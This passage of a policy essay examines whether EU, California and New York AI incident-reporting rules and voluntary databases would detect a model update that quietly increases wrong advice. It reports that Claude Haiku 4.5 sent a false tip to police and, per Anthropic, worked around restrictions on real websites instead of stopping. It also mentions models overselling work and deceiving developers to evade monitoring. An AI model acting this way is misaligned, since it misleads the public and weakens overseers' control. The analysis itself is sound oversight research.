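General planning advice isn't a high-risk use, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to it. A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, and a patient's death is a listed harm. Suppose an update to such a system raised deaths at one hospital from 100 to 105 in every 10,000 patients. A suspicion is legally enough to require a report, but deaths would vary by about ten from year to year through chance alone, so nobody would have reason to suspect the system.

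Article 73 also applies to few systems so far. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

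For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable ones to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

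Companies can meet this duty by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It sets deadlines of two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm. An initial report must give the incident's start and end dates, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events. A root-cause analysis comes later.

A company that had measured both versions of its planning model could fill in nearly all of this. It would know the date of the update, which customers had received plans and how much more often the plans were wrong. It could show that the update had caused losses on average, but not which particular losses it had caused. Its lawyers might still decide that the losses weren't serious harm to property, but they would have to consider the question. A company that had only its users' ratings would have no reason to ask its lawyers about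 it.

The code requires companies to monitor their models after release, but the first method on its list of examples is collecting feedback from users. In the planning example, users would notice errors in 135,000 plans a year instead of 240,000, so the plans would seem to have improved, judging by user feedback. Supporting independent scientific studies of the model, which is also on the list, would be more likely to find the problem, but the code doesn't require any particular method.

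### California, New York and voluntary databases

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the law, which lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
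- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The $1.55 billion of extra losses exceeds the financial threshold, but it comes from many separate plans, and bad advice isn't one of the listed acts. The law would therefore not cover the harm, even if the company had excellent evidence of its cause.

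The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but the model must have got around its developer's monitoring. A model that oversells its work to a customer, for example by persuading a manager to accept a double-counted saving, has not done that.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, so the planning advice would fall outside that definition for the same reason. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, which wouldn't have depended on an incident,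 but the final version leaves them out. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the state attorney general enforces the law and that it gives private parties no right to sue.

Voluntary databases have looser criteria. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts alleged harms and near misses, so contributors don't have to prove that an AI was responsible, but they do have to suspect it. Suppose that errors in one in 100 of the wrong plans customers act on are later discovered, that customers blame the AI in one in ten of those cases, and that they report one in 100 of the cases they blame on it. The database would receive about two reports a year on version 1 and three on version 2. Nobody could tell from these reports that the number of undetected errors had almost doubled.

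The table shows what each system would lack if it had to record the planning update.

| | Status in December 2026 | Listed harm | Causal link | Reporter who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | In force, but no classification rules until December 2027 | Doubtful, and planning advice isn't a high-risk use | Missing for any single loss | Missing |
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | Doubtful | Missing for any single loss | Missing |
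| California | In force | Missing | Missing for any single loss | Missing |
| New York | Starts January 2027 | Missing | Missing for any single loss | Missing |
| Voluntary databases | Open to anyone | Almost any harm will do | An allegation is enough | Missing |

Legislators could add financial loss to the list of harms and accept statistical evidence of cause. They would still receive no report unless someone had compared the two versions using a better measure than ratings.

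### A false tip to the police

Even an obvious error can take months to reach the people responsible. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

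Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This error should have been easy to catch, because it happened at a definite time and reached people whose job is to judge tips. But the police presumably had no sign that the sender was an AI, and Anthropic didn't know there was anything to look for.

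A shorter legal deadline wouldn't have helped. In the EU and California, the deadline is counted from when someone becomes aware of the incident, so the two months before anyone noticed don't count. The tip also doesn't seem to fit any of California's four categories, since it injured nobody and misled the police, not Anthropic. Under the European code it might at most be a near miss, which companies have to report only when it seems connected with a serious incident.

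Counting the reporting deadline from discovery is fair, because nobody can report what they don't know. But a company that searches its records carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't. The European code's monitoring requirement reduces the advantage of not searching, but doesn't remove it.

Wrong plans would be harder to find in a company's records than the tip was. Someone looking for misuse of websites can search for every time the model filled in a form. But the record of a wrong plan shows that a customer asked for a plan, received it and pressed thumbs-up.

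### Reports and assessors that don't wait for an incident

Some rules require companies to publish information whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

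The planning update could be large enough to require one of these reports. The company would have to state the new version's release date, intended uses and supported languages, but not how often its plans were wrong.

The European code goes further by requiring a company, before release, to give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. The report must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a company might have to examine a model's mistakes. But it would examine them to assess large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, rather than to find out whether customers get good advice.

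The code also normally requires independent outside testing but exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. This makes sense for weapons, where less ability means less danger. But an update that made a model worse at planning could also more easily avoid outside testing, unless the company knew the model had become more manipulative.

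Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Like the classification rules, it starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and it won't cover general planning advice. None of the other rules requires a company to measure how often users accept wrong work.

Outside assessors who work within a company could measure this without a reporting rule. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

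In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

How much these terms restrict the assessors will depend on how the companies use them. Most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential, so OpenAI's right to redact could remove a lot. Anthropic's right is narrower as written, but redactions can still hide important evidence. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, for example, came partly from examples that Anthropic had kept out of its public risk report. OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, though an assessor that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. The European code is firmer about delays, and a company's disclosure policy normally can't delay findings from the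 independent evaluators the code covers by more than 30 business days.

METR could choose some of the code and research that Anthropic's employees had accepted from Claude, have experts spend days checking it, and publish the share that was wrong. That would directly measure undetected errors at one of the companies that rely most on AI. But METR isn't obliged to use its access this way, and organisations worried about catastrophic risks may reasonably put other questions first.

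### Why it still makes sense to report events

Rules based on events take little work to comply with and are fairly easy to enforce. A critical safety incident report to California needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If a model contributes to a death, a relative, a journalist or an employee may reveal it, and a regulator can then check whether the company reported it on time.

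A general duty to assess quality is also easier for a company to turn into paperwork than a duty to report a death. The company could write 200 pages about its commitment to accuracy without giving any useful numbers. Making every error reportable would not help either. Version 2 produces 450,000 wrong plans a year, and a regulator who received a report on each would have trouble finding the important ones.

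Regulators could require a small audit instead. Experts who could recognise a wrong plan would need to check about 130 accepted plans from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 21% to 36% in the share that are wrong. At a day per plan, the audit would take one expert a little over a year and cost far less than the $1.55 billion in losses. Regulators could also plant errors in the plans to estimate how many mistakes the experts miss.

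Such an audit would be harder to enforce than an incident deadline. The company would know better than the regulator which plans were easy, and would have a reason to choose those plans and to pick lenient experts. A regulator could prevent some of this by drawing the sample and appointing the experts itself. It couldn't do much about plans whose faults no expert can recognise, and in strategic advice those may do the most damage.

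Even without audits, incident reports are worth having for the disasters they cover, as long as people don't treat a lack of reports as evidence that AI work is correct. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary would not change if every company switched from version 1 to version 2.
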